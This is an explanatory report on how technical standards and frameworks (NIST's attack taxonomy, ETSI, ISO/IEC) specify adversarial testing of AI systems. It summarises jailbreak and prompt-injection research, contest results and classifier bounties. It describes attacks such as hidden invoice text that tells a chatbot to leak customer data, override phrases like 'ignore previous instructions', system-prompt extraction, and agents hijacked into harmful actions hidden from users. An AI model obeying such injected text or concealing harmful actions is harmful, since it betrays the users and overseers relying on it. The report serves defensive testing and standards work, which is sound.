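# How technical standards and industry frameworks treat adversarial testing of AI models

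## Adversarial testing and what a standard can require of it

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking an AI system to find inputs or actions that make it fail. Ordinary testing measures how a system handles typical cases, while adversarial testing looks for the unusual cases that a motivated attacker would eventually find. A system that does well on ordinary tests can do badly on adversarial ones. Standards bodies and industry groups have published many documents on adversarial testing, but their requirements differ widely because the term can mean an afternoon spent trying known tricks or several months of work by specialists.

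### A chatbot and a fraud detector

A retailer might run its customer-service chatbot on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer in text. The retailer uses standing instructions, called the system prompt, to tell the chatbot to help with orders, keep other customers' data private, and approve no refund above 50 euros. Customers can type questions and upload files such as receipts or invoices.

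One way to attack a model is to ask it to play a character who has no rules, and so get it to explain how to forge a receipt. An input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent is called a jailbreak. Another way is to type that the earlier instructions no longer apply and that the refund limit is now 5,000 euros. This is prompt injection, which is text that overrides the intended instructions. A single message can be both, since "jailbreak" describes the attacker's goal and "prompt injection" describes the method.

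The text can come from someone other than the user. Suppose a dishonest seller sends out invoices with white text on a white background that tells any AI system reading the file to pass on the customer's address and order history. When a customer uploads the invoice to a chatbot, the chatbot reads the hidden text along with the rest. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this indirect prompt injection and notes that the user is often the one harmed. It attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which leaves them no reliable way to tell the two apart.

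A fraud detector is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, in this case card payments into genuine and fraudulent. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of a payment into three groups: those the fraudster controls, such as the amount; those the fraudster knows but cannot change, such as the card number; and those the fraudster cannot see, such as the card's payment history. The fraudster picks an amount, submits the payment, learns whether the detector let it through, and tries again with the next transaction. The fraudster can lose the card when a payment is blocked, so the supply of cards limits the number of tries. Somebody attacking an image classifier can usually send many trial queries before the real attack, whereas here every query is an attempted fraud. However, the payment does not have to look normal to a person, because investigators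 examine only a few suspicious transactions.

An attack that fools a fraud-detection model in a test may be impossible for a fraudster to carry out. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) includes a fraudulent transaction that a simple statistical model classified as genuine after shifts of about 2.2 in its features. The time and amount barely changed. Most of the shifted features were outputs of principal component analysis, which compresses raw data into abstract numbers that a person paying with a stolen card does not enter. According to *FraudBench* (2026), a changed prediction is not enough to count an attack on a fraud-detection model as successful, and a finding about robustness may reflect the test protocol more than the model.

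Lunghi and colleagues limit how many payments the fraudster can make. This is an attacker budget, which covers the attempts, queries, time, computing power, money, skill and access a test allows the attacker. The near-uniform shift of 2.2 in *Foe for Fraud* looks like the result of a perturbation budget, which limits how far an attacker may change an input. A test plan can set one budget without limiting the other, so a cap of 2.2 per feature doesn't show how many attempts the attacker needed.

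### What testers know, and who they are

White-box testers have full knowledge of the model's internals, while black-box testers have access only to its inputs and outputs. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues places a range of gray-box cases in between, but these labels are not always applied consistently. Lunghi and colleagues present their attack as black-box, yet their fraudster knows how the system constructs its features, which is a common gray-box assumption in the NIST taxonomy. Quite different tests could therefore satisfy a standard that calls for "black-box testing" without further detail.

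Access is also separate from adaptation. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts with the target's defences in mind. Full access makes this easier, but testers with access to every parameter of the model can still run a fixed list of prompts written beforehand. Testers without inside access can adapt by noticing which words trigger a filter and rewriting the attack without them.

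Red teaming is adversarial testing organised as an exercise, in which people or tools play the attacker against a stated objective. The usual definitions do not require a human team. The NIST glossary defines it as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", and Vassilev and colleagues describe an automated form in which one model writes the attacks, a second is the target and a third judges the answers.

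### Three questions to put to a document

Suppose a standard contains the sentence "The developer shall test the chatbot for prompt injection." The sentence specifies only the type of attack, so a developer could comply by uploading one file that contains a well-known attack phrase, seeing the chatbot ignore it, and recording a pass. Readers can ask three questions to find out how much more than this a document requires.

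A standard can require testers to adapt their attacks to the system's defences, with a clause such as "Testers shall inspect the defences and redesign their attacks in the light of what they find." Suppose a retailer's chatbot has a filter that rejects files containing "ignore previous instructions". If testers use only a fixed list of attacks built around that phrase, every attack will fail and the test report will make the chatbot look secure. Under this clause, they would have to try the same instruction in another language or split it across two files. An assessor could check compliance by asking for a record of the defences examined and of the attacks before and after they were redesigned.

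A standard can set how much effort the attacker gets, for example "at least N attempts for each attack goal, or H hours, by testers of skill S". This is a test adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when enough testing has been done. Without one, testers could truthfully report "we found no successful attack" just by stopping early enough. For the fraud detector, N is roughly the number of cards a criminal can get hold of, but the chatbot has no similar limit because an attacker who meets a refusal can open a new conversation. Older security evaluation standards turn this kind of effort into a graded score called the attack potential.

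The number of attempts also affects what a result means. The attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts or the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal, and the two can differ widely. If testers upload 100 malicious files ten times each, and 30 of the files each work exactly once, the rate is 3% by attempts and 30% by files.

A standard can require human testers by specifying "at least K people with stated expertise" who devise attacks and try them. Someone who only starts a script does not count as a human tester. A requirement for "red teaming" leaves unclear whether human testers are needed, because people use the term loosely.

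There is reason to think all this affects results. Vassilev and colleagues write that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers "with more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit, and that researchers have a history of publishing defences that stronger attacks then break.

The rules for writing standards also support using figures. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2021), which govern how the two bodies draft their own documents, allow only requirements that can be verified objectively and rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". By that measure, a standard that requires "adequate adversarial testing" should replace "adequate" with something verifiable, such as "40 hours by two testers".

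Committees have respectable reasons not to specify an amount of testing effort. Attack techniques change quickly, and a value for N may be out of date by the time a standard appears. Under the same rules, a standard should also specify performance rather than design. A standard for tables, for example, should set the stability and strength a table needs without requiring four wooden legs. A committee following that principle might write "the chatbot shall resist prompt injection" and omit the hours and the number of testers. But the rules also bar it from specifying a product's reliability when no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and no test can verify that a chatbot resists every possible injection. A test can only verify that the chatbot resisted a given amount of effort, so the requirement still has to state that amount.

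As a compromise, a standard could leave the number open and require the developer to declare it. ISO/IEC allow this for complex products if the standard specifies how to measure and state the value, but not for health and safety requirements. For adversarial testing, the developer would have to publish the attacker budget next to the result, which would at least let a buyer compare two chatbots.

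### Shall, should and a four-step scale

On each of the three questions a document can stand at one of four steps: not mentioned, mentioned, recommended or required. For human testers, invented wording at each step might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | "The developer shall test the system for jailbreaks." |
| Mentioned | "Red teams can consist of people, software or both." |
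| Recommended | "The developer should engage at least two people with experience of attacking language models." |
| Required | "The developer shall engage at least two people with experience of attacking language models." |

The first row ranks lowest even though it contains a "shall", because it makes testing compulsory without specifying who does it.

The last two rows differ by one word. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which a developer has to meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable without excluding others. ISO and IEC reserve "must" for outside constraints such as laws, not for stronger requirements, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, allows it only in quotations. An imperative such as "Switch on the recorder" is a requirement in an ISO test procedure but only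 advice in a volunteer-written guide.

Under ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), developers "shall" ensure that the systems they release have been tested as part of a security assessment, and "should" use independent testers with relevant technical skills for security testing. Because "should" marks a recommendation, a company that relies entirely on its own staff for this testing can still claim conformity.

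Standards also separate normative text, which a developer must meet to claim conformity, from informative text, which only explains or advises. References are divided the same way. The ETSI standard has no normative references, and it lists well-known catalogs of AI attacks and countermeasures from MITRE and OWASP as informative references, which "are not required for conformance".

Optional text can still carry some legal weight. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warn that in a dispute, judges and contractual partners may conclude that a company knew of such content and had to observe it. Even a "shall" binds a company only if a law or contract refers to the standard, or if the company wants to claim conformity.

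### Types of document and the bodies behind them

A European Standard carries the most formal weight of the documents ETSI publishes on AI security. According to ETSI's *Understanding standards*, a technical committee drafts it, Europe's national standards organisations approve it, and it must then become a national standard in each country. A technical specification also contains requirements, but its drafting committee can approve it alone, which is quicker. A technical report contains explanatory material. ETSI published the baseline requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European Standard that December, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text.

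ISO and IEC, the two international standards organisations that work jointly on AI, use the same names slightly differently. Their technical specifications can contain requirements, and cover subjects on which an International Standard is not yet possible because support is lacking, consensus is in doubt or the technology is still changing. A technical report cannot contain requirements or even recommendations, so it can rank no higher than "mentioned" on the four-step scale. The ISO (2025) catalogue entry for TS 42119-2, on testing AI systems, gives the status as "International Standard published", although the document is a technical specification.

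A taxonomy is an organized set of terms for attacks, and a community list is a collection of risks or techniques that practitioners compile and revise. An organization cannot claim or lose conformity to either, so these documents can recommend a practice but not require it.

The ISO and IEC documents on AI come from a joint committee, JTC 1/SC 42. ISO's *conformity assessment* page defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not issue certificates itself; outside certification bodies do. ETSI's AI security documents come from its technical committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence. A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives assessors guidance on checking systems against the baseline requirements.

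Staff at NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote the attack taxonomy with co-authors from a university, a company and the British government's AI Security Institute. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and organisations cannot be certified against it. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, which also sets no requirements. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community of mostly volunteer security specialists who write risk lists and testing guides. Its risk lists offer no certification either, but a customer can write "test against the OWASP list" into a contract, and the supplier then has to do it.

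## Experiments on adaptive attacks, repeated attempts and human attackers

The argument over how to test a defence began before today's chatbots, with adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as photographs, that an attacker changes slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing a defence against such inputs quickly turned out to be wrong, largely because security is difficult to evaluate. Their guidelines list accepted practices and common pitfalls for people who test defences.

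A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences recently presented at three leading machine-learning conferences and defeated them all. The defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks, so a clause that only requires "adaptive attacks" can still allow a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to cover a range of techniques, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. No single attack strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each needs careful tuning to its target.

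### Attacks built for the target

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much adapting attacks matters when the target is an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiment, which used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated settings from ETH Zurich. In each setting, an agent works on an ordinary task and encounters an indirect prompt injection like the one in the seller's invoice. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected task.

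The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random portion of the tasks in one setting. When they tried these attacks on tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know the target's environment in detail.

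AgentDojo normally scores one attempt per scenario, so the jump comes more from better-tailored attacks than from extra attempts, although the red teamers presumably made many attempts while developing those attacks. CAISI doesn't report how many hours they spent. The experiment also tested only one model, now two years old, in simulated settings.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale for language models, attacking twelve published defences of four kinds: extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filter models that flag suspicious text, and hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve. For example, MetaSecAlign, a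 model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The methods were mostly familiar ones that the researchers tuned to each defence and ran for longer. In the search attack, one language model proposes an attack, the program tries it on the target and scores the outcome, and the best candidates go back to the language model as material for the next proposal. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. These are the results for GPT-5 Mini, a model that AgentDojo's fixed attack never fooled:

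| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Scenarios broken by the fixed attack | Scenarios broken by the adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 0% | 75% | 45 |
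| Model Armor (filter) | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 71% | 110 |

A tester using only the fixed attack would have recorded eight perfect scores and could not have distinguished the undefended model from the defended ones. Under the adaptive search, PromptGuard made no difference and the Protect AI filter did slightly worse than no defence, though the researchers left some tasks out of the filter's row. The medians cover only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

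The table compares a single fixed template with a search that both adapted and had hundreds of queries, so it doesn't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of more attempts. One result for the defence MELON comes closer to separating them. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search broke 76% of scenarios when it had feedback from the target but no information about the defence, and 95% when Nasr and colleagues also gave it full knowledge of how MELON works.

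The twelve results are a poor basis for ranking the defences, because they are not comparable with one another. The researchers followed each defence's original test set-up and chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed, which is a fair way to find out whether a defence breaks.

A public contest also suggests how much a fixed list can miss. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack agents built on 13 models. Contestants succeeded against every model. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

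Afterwards the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although contestants who targeted Opus 4.5 directly had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. The value of a fixed list of attacks therefore depends heavily on which models the attacks were developed against. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks that worked on weak ones will get a clean report, even if the model is vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at it.

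### One attempt or many

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. CAISI tested attacks on five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%, so some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time. Repetition helps when an attack works occasionally, but an attacker whose attack never works needs a different one. This is a reason for a standard to call for both repeated attempts and adaptation.

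*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier and larger Gray Swan contest, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in March and April 2025, for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers then picked 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. The models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of target behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most reached nearly 100% with ten. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, a beginner starting without such a collection would need more tries.

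The contest also shows how much a success rate depends on its denominator. Participants achieved about 62,000 policy violations, roughly 3.4% of all attempts. The organisers' average, calculated by user session, is 12.7%. Counted by target behaviour, the rate is 100% for every model. All three figures are correct, but a supplier free to choose among them will probably report the lowest.

In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues found success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts, which someone attacking a chatbot can make in an afternoon. In practice, the chance varied widely between scenarios. No attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios, although contestants made on average more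 than 300 attempts at each.

The query budget a test needs depends on the target. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries to break an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 110 to break GPT-5 Mini defended by MELON. A test that stopped at 50 queries would have caught most of the successes against Gemini but missed more than half of those against GPT-5 Mini. Because the attack was the same in both cases, a standards committee could not have derived either number from the type of attack.

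Attempts also differ in how much they add. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that several separate runs would find more than one long run, because results varied a lot between runs. But in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate until the end. This is partly because contestants could reuse a working template elsewhere, and probably also because hundreds of people bring more ideas than one program. A standard that sets a number of attempts would have to say whether they may all come from the same run of the same tool.

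### People against automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants did not know which defences were in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live and revise their attacks. The contestants and the automated search were both tested on 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

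This compares a crowd with a single automated run, so the researchers also looked at individuals. Three people had attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. Contestants' effort also varied widely between scenarios. These results suggest that one competent person does about as well as one automated run, and that the human advantage comes from having many people. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and newer models have since surpassed it, so the balance between people and automated search may have shifted.

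The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on who takes part. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with eleven challenges that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 217 active players, about 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, where the system had several layers of defence. A developer who hired one of these players at random would have had about a one in three chance of learning that the last system could be broken. With three players working independently, the chance rises to about 71%. Professional testers may do better than these volunteers in a game, but the figures give some idea of how much a clause such as "at least K people" improves the chance of finding a weakness.

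The contest analysed by Dziemian and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A single participant wrote all 63 attacks in the most versatile family, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes of wording. Without this participant, several models might have looked safer. The researchers also warn that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and that contestants divided their effort unevenly between models.

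Contests have further limits as a model for testing. Contestants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues saw the whole conversation their text would enter and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers would usually have to find out. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On the other hand, each attack had only a single turn, so contestants could not build up pressure over a longer exchange. The researchers call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind and advise against reading them as a measure of security in real use.

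CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* nevertheless supports such contests. Its argument is that current models increasingly withstand known fixed attacks, so a benchmark built from these attacks is no longer very informative. The contest has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in software set-ups that companies use.

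None of these studies gives people and programs equal time, money and information, so the size of the human advantage is still uncertain. People found attacks that the automated search missed, which supports including them. It does not support replacing the search with people, since two of the three most persistent contestants would have found less than the search did.

### Defences that held out

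Some defences withstand this kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues left out one family of designs, in which the agent fixes its plan of action before it reads any outside text. Malicious instructions then arrive too late to change the plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, such an agent can do fewer things, because many tasks require it to read something before deciding what to do.

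The strongest counter-evidence from paid human attackers concerns constitutional classifiers, a safeguard from the AI company Anthropic. These are separate models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype against universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The test used ten such questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

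The company invited 405 people through HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 per report. An estimated 183 of them actively participated over two months. The researchers used usage logs and participants' own accounts to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants knew the system's architecture and were told which of their answers had passed, which made it easier to adapt their attacks. None of the 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine showed answers to more than six questions at that level.

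This is far more human effort than most of the tests described so far, and the defence held. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, and few companies could sell a product that did so. Sharma and colleagues also note that participants qualified for payment as soon as an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, which gave them little reason to look for anything stronger. The hours may also be overestimated, they add, because they are partly self-reported.

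In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day test would have missed the four entrants who did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

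According to Anthropic, two features made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have spotted persistent attackers and patched the gaps. The prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 that the company announced on the third day may also have affected the result.

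Later versions also resisted attacks for long periods but were occasionally broken. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report four more human red-teaming campaigns, each against a different system. They count a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries by red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme |
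|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Red teamers reported that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation. The one universal jailbreak against its successor took 100 hours to find. The production version faced about 1,736 hours of attack. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which answers the main objection to the 2025 prototype.

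Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version in more than half a million queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The single vulnerability found in the production version is also too few to prove an improvement, because at the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced fewer than two on average.

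In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced a fully automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which works even when the attacker can see only whether an input was blocked. UK AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. The method also beat OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5, without starting from a human-written attack. Six years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had ruled out automating adaptive attacks, though for a different kind of target. In 2025 a test plan for this sort of defence could reasonably have relied on people alone, but it would now have to include an automated tool of this kind.

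UK AISI's broader record suggests that test reports should include the effort a jailbreak took as well as the outcome. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the time needed has changed. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's red teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. A buyer who saw only "jailbreak found" on both test reports could not tell that the later model was much harder to break.

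## The NIST taxonomy of adversarial machine learning

Researchers have published more attacks on machine-learning systems than any tester could try. In the NIST taxonomy of March 2025 (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 papers on the subject posted to a single preprint server since 2021. They classify the common types of attack, describe the known countermeasures and cite 449 works. They drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research.

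The taxonomy is built from research papers, so it mostly reflects what researchers study, and criminals may work differently. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using the mathematical optimisation described in much of the literature. People who tried to fool the face recognition service ID.me in 2020 wore masks or showed pictures of somebody else. Such incidents take up only a few pages of the taxonomy, and researchers have demonstrated many of the other attacks only in the laboratory.

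### Five dimensions of an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions, starting with the type of system. Predictive AI, such as the fraud detector, sorts inputs into classes or estimates a number. Generative AI, such as the retailer's chatbot, produces text, images or other content. Each type has its own chapter, with a diagram and a list of attacks.

The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur. Poisoning attacks take place during training. For instance, a fraudster might get stolen-card payments recorded as genuine in a bank's data, so that the next version of its fraud detector learns to accept them. Other attacks target the finished model. In an evasion attack, the fraudster changes the payment to get it past the detector, without altering the model.

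An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (availability breakdown), make it give wrong results (integrity violation) or extract private information (privacy compromise). Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. An example is asking a chatbot to play a character who explains how to forge a receipt.

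Capabilities are the things an attacker can reach or alter. For predictive AI, they include the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at the time of use, and query access, which means sending inputs and seeing the outputs. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read. The seller with the doctored invoice has this power without typing anything into the chatbot. Some attacks need more than one capability. In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, for example, an attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images, and later to any image they want the model to misread.

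The last dimension is knowledge, which runs from white-box through gray-box to black-box. The two running examples come out as follows:

| Dimension | Fraudster who varies the amount of a payment | Seller who hides instructions in an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
| Life-cycle stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity violation | Privacy compromise |
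| Capability | Query access, control of inputs | Resource control |
| Knowledge | Black-box or gray-box | Black-box |

Every entry would be the same whether the fraudster had three stolen cards or three thousand. The five dimensions cover what an attacker wants, can reach and knows, but not how long the attacker keeps trying or how skilled they are.

### Prompt injection in the numbered index

The 2025 edition opens with an index that gives each type of attack a number, so that other documents can refer to it. NISTAML.01 to NISTAML.04 stand for the goals of availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, and NISTAML.05 stands for attacks through the supply chain. The index lists 23 numbered attacks under these headings, several of them under more than one.

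Prompt injection, NISTAML.018, is the only attack listed under all four goals. In the case of the retailer's chatbot, a customer could use it to:

- tie up the chatbot with an endless task, so that other customers have to wait (availability);
- get a refund of 5,000 euros approved (integrity);
- make the chatbot reveal its system prompt or another customer's data (privacy);
- obtain instructions for forging a receipt (misuse).

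A privacy attack can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat all sentences in the conversation, extracted more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

The index number NISTAML.018 refers to a section on direct prompting attacks, which are carried out by the system's own user. The section gives misuse, privacy and integrity as examples of attackers' goals, but not availability. The techniques it describes vary widely. Some manual ones exploit the model's tendency to follow instructions, for example by telling it to begin its answer with a confirmation or never to refuse. Others put the request into a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover, such as Morse code or a less common language. Other techniques search for attacks automatically or use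 one model to attack another. A supplier who reports that a chatbot was "tested for NISTAML.018" may have tried all of these techniques or only one.

Such a report is also ambiguous about indirect prompt injection. The glossary defines it as a type of prompt injection, so a customer might expect NISTAML.018 to include it, but the index lists it separately as NISTAML.015. A chatbot could therefore pass every test under NISTAML.018 without being tested for indirect injection, such as through a doctored invoice.

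The numbering also has small faults. NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017 appear in the body of the taxonomy but not in the index. Since June 2025, NIST's publication page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice about an error on the page where the index begins. These faults could cause trouble once contracts and software refer to the numbers. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a slide presentation by Vassilev (2025), lists help with "building compliance-checking products" among the benefits of the index. Such a product could check that a supplier has a test result for each of the 23 attacks, but it would need information from elsewhere to check whether the tests were any good.

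### Changes since January 2024

In its summary of the new edition, NIST lists the index and a restructured chapter on generative AI as the two main changes. Cisco, which employs two of the co-authors, describes the previous edition's treatment of generative AI as preliminary.

In the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues called the fourth goal "abuse" and defined it as repurposing a system for the attacker's ends, such as producing hate speech or malicious code. The 2025 edition replaced this with misuse enablement, which depends on the restrictions that the owner has set. This gives testers something more definite to check, because they can read a restriction and try to get round it. But the result also depends on how much the owner chose to forbid, so a chatbot with no restriction on explaining how to forge receipts cannot fail a test for it.

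The 2025 edition also covers testing in more detail, with new sections on the security of agents, on benchmarks and on the difficulty of evaluating defences. The 2024 edition grouped the countermeasures against direct prompt injection into training, careful wording of prompts, and detection. The 2025 edition adds a separate entry for evaluation, which covers automated assessments, expert red teaming and bug bounties.

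The 2025 edition dropped some figures on attacker effort. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that automated red teaming might need only dozens of queries for each successful jailbreak, and that an attacker could cause targeted failures by poisoning 0.001% of a training set collected from the web. The 2025 edition describes the same kinds of attack, but it omits the number of queries and gives the amount of poisoned data as "a relatively small portion". Research had moved on, and the old figures may no longer have been representative, but the new edition doesn't include comparable ones.

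### Advice on adaptive attacks

Most of the taxonomy describes what researchers have done, and only a few sentences tell the reader what to do. A report that an attack broke a defence is not advice to repeat that attack. Vassilev and colleagues write that the content "reflects recommended practices", so nothing in this voluntary guidance can rank higher than "recommended" on the four-step scale.

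In the chapter on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues write, "Mitigations need to be evaluated against strong adaptive attacks." They cite Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen defences, in support. They add that researchers who propose a new defence should also try to break it. They admit that this is difficult and takes time, so researchers often do it less thoroughly than they should.

This advice is mainly for researchers with a new defence to publish. A retailer that buys a chatbot and adds a filter would probably turn instead to the chapter on generative AI. That chapter has no comparable sentence about adaptive attacks, although the general advice on new defences presumably applies there too. It lists public benchmarks and tools, including AgentDojo, whose fixed attacks missed weaknesses that adaptive ones found in the experiments by CAISI and by Nasr and colleagues. Vassilev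 and colleagues do not warn that a good score on a fixed benchmark may mean very little.

The taxonomy also needs to define "adaptive attack", which has no entry in its glossary. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as part of white-box testing, in which the attacker knows what defences are in place. This suits research on image classifiers, where the attacker often has a copy of the model, but not attackers who adapt without inside knowledge, as the contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues did. Elsewhere in the taxonomy, "adaptive" describes an attack that begins with harmless questions and works towards a forbidden one over several turns. A standard that used the word without defining it could end up requiring tests with any of these kinds of attack.

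### No measure of effort

Vassilev and colleagues do not set an amount of effort for any test. They come closest when they remark that recent black-box evasion attacks succeed with relatively few queries, "typically less than 1000". This figure describes how efficient attacks are in research papers. It would make a poor test condition, because a limit of a thousand queries would be very generous for a fraudster with a few stolen cards but modest for somebody attacking a chatbot.

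Vassilev and colleagues write that limiting the number of queries per user may make attacks harder, but they warn that well-resourced attackers can get round such limits when trying to copy a model. A tester would need to know the limit to choose a realistic number of queries. If the retailer allows each customer 50 messages a day, for instance, a test could use 50 messages to represent a single customer and many more to represent somebody with several accounts.

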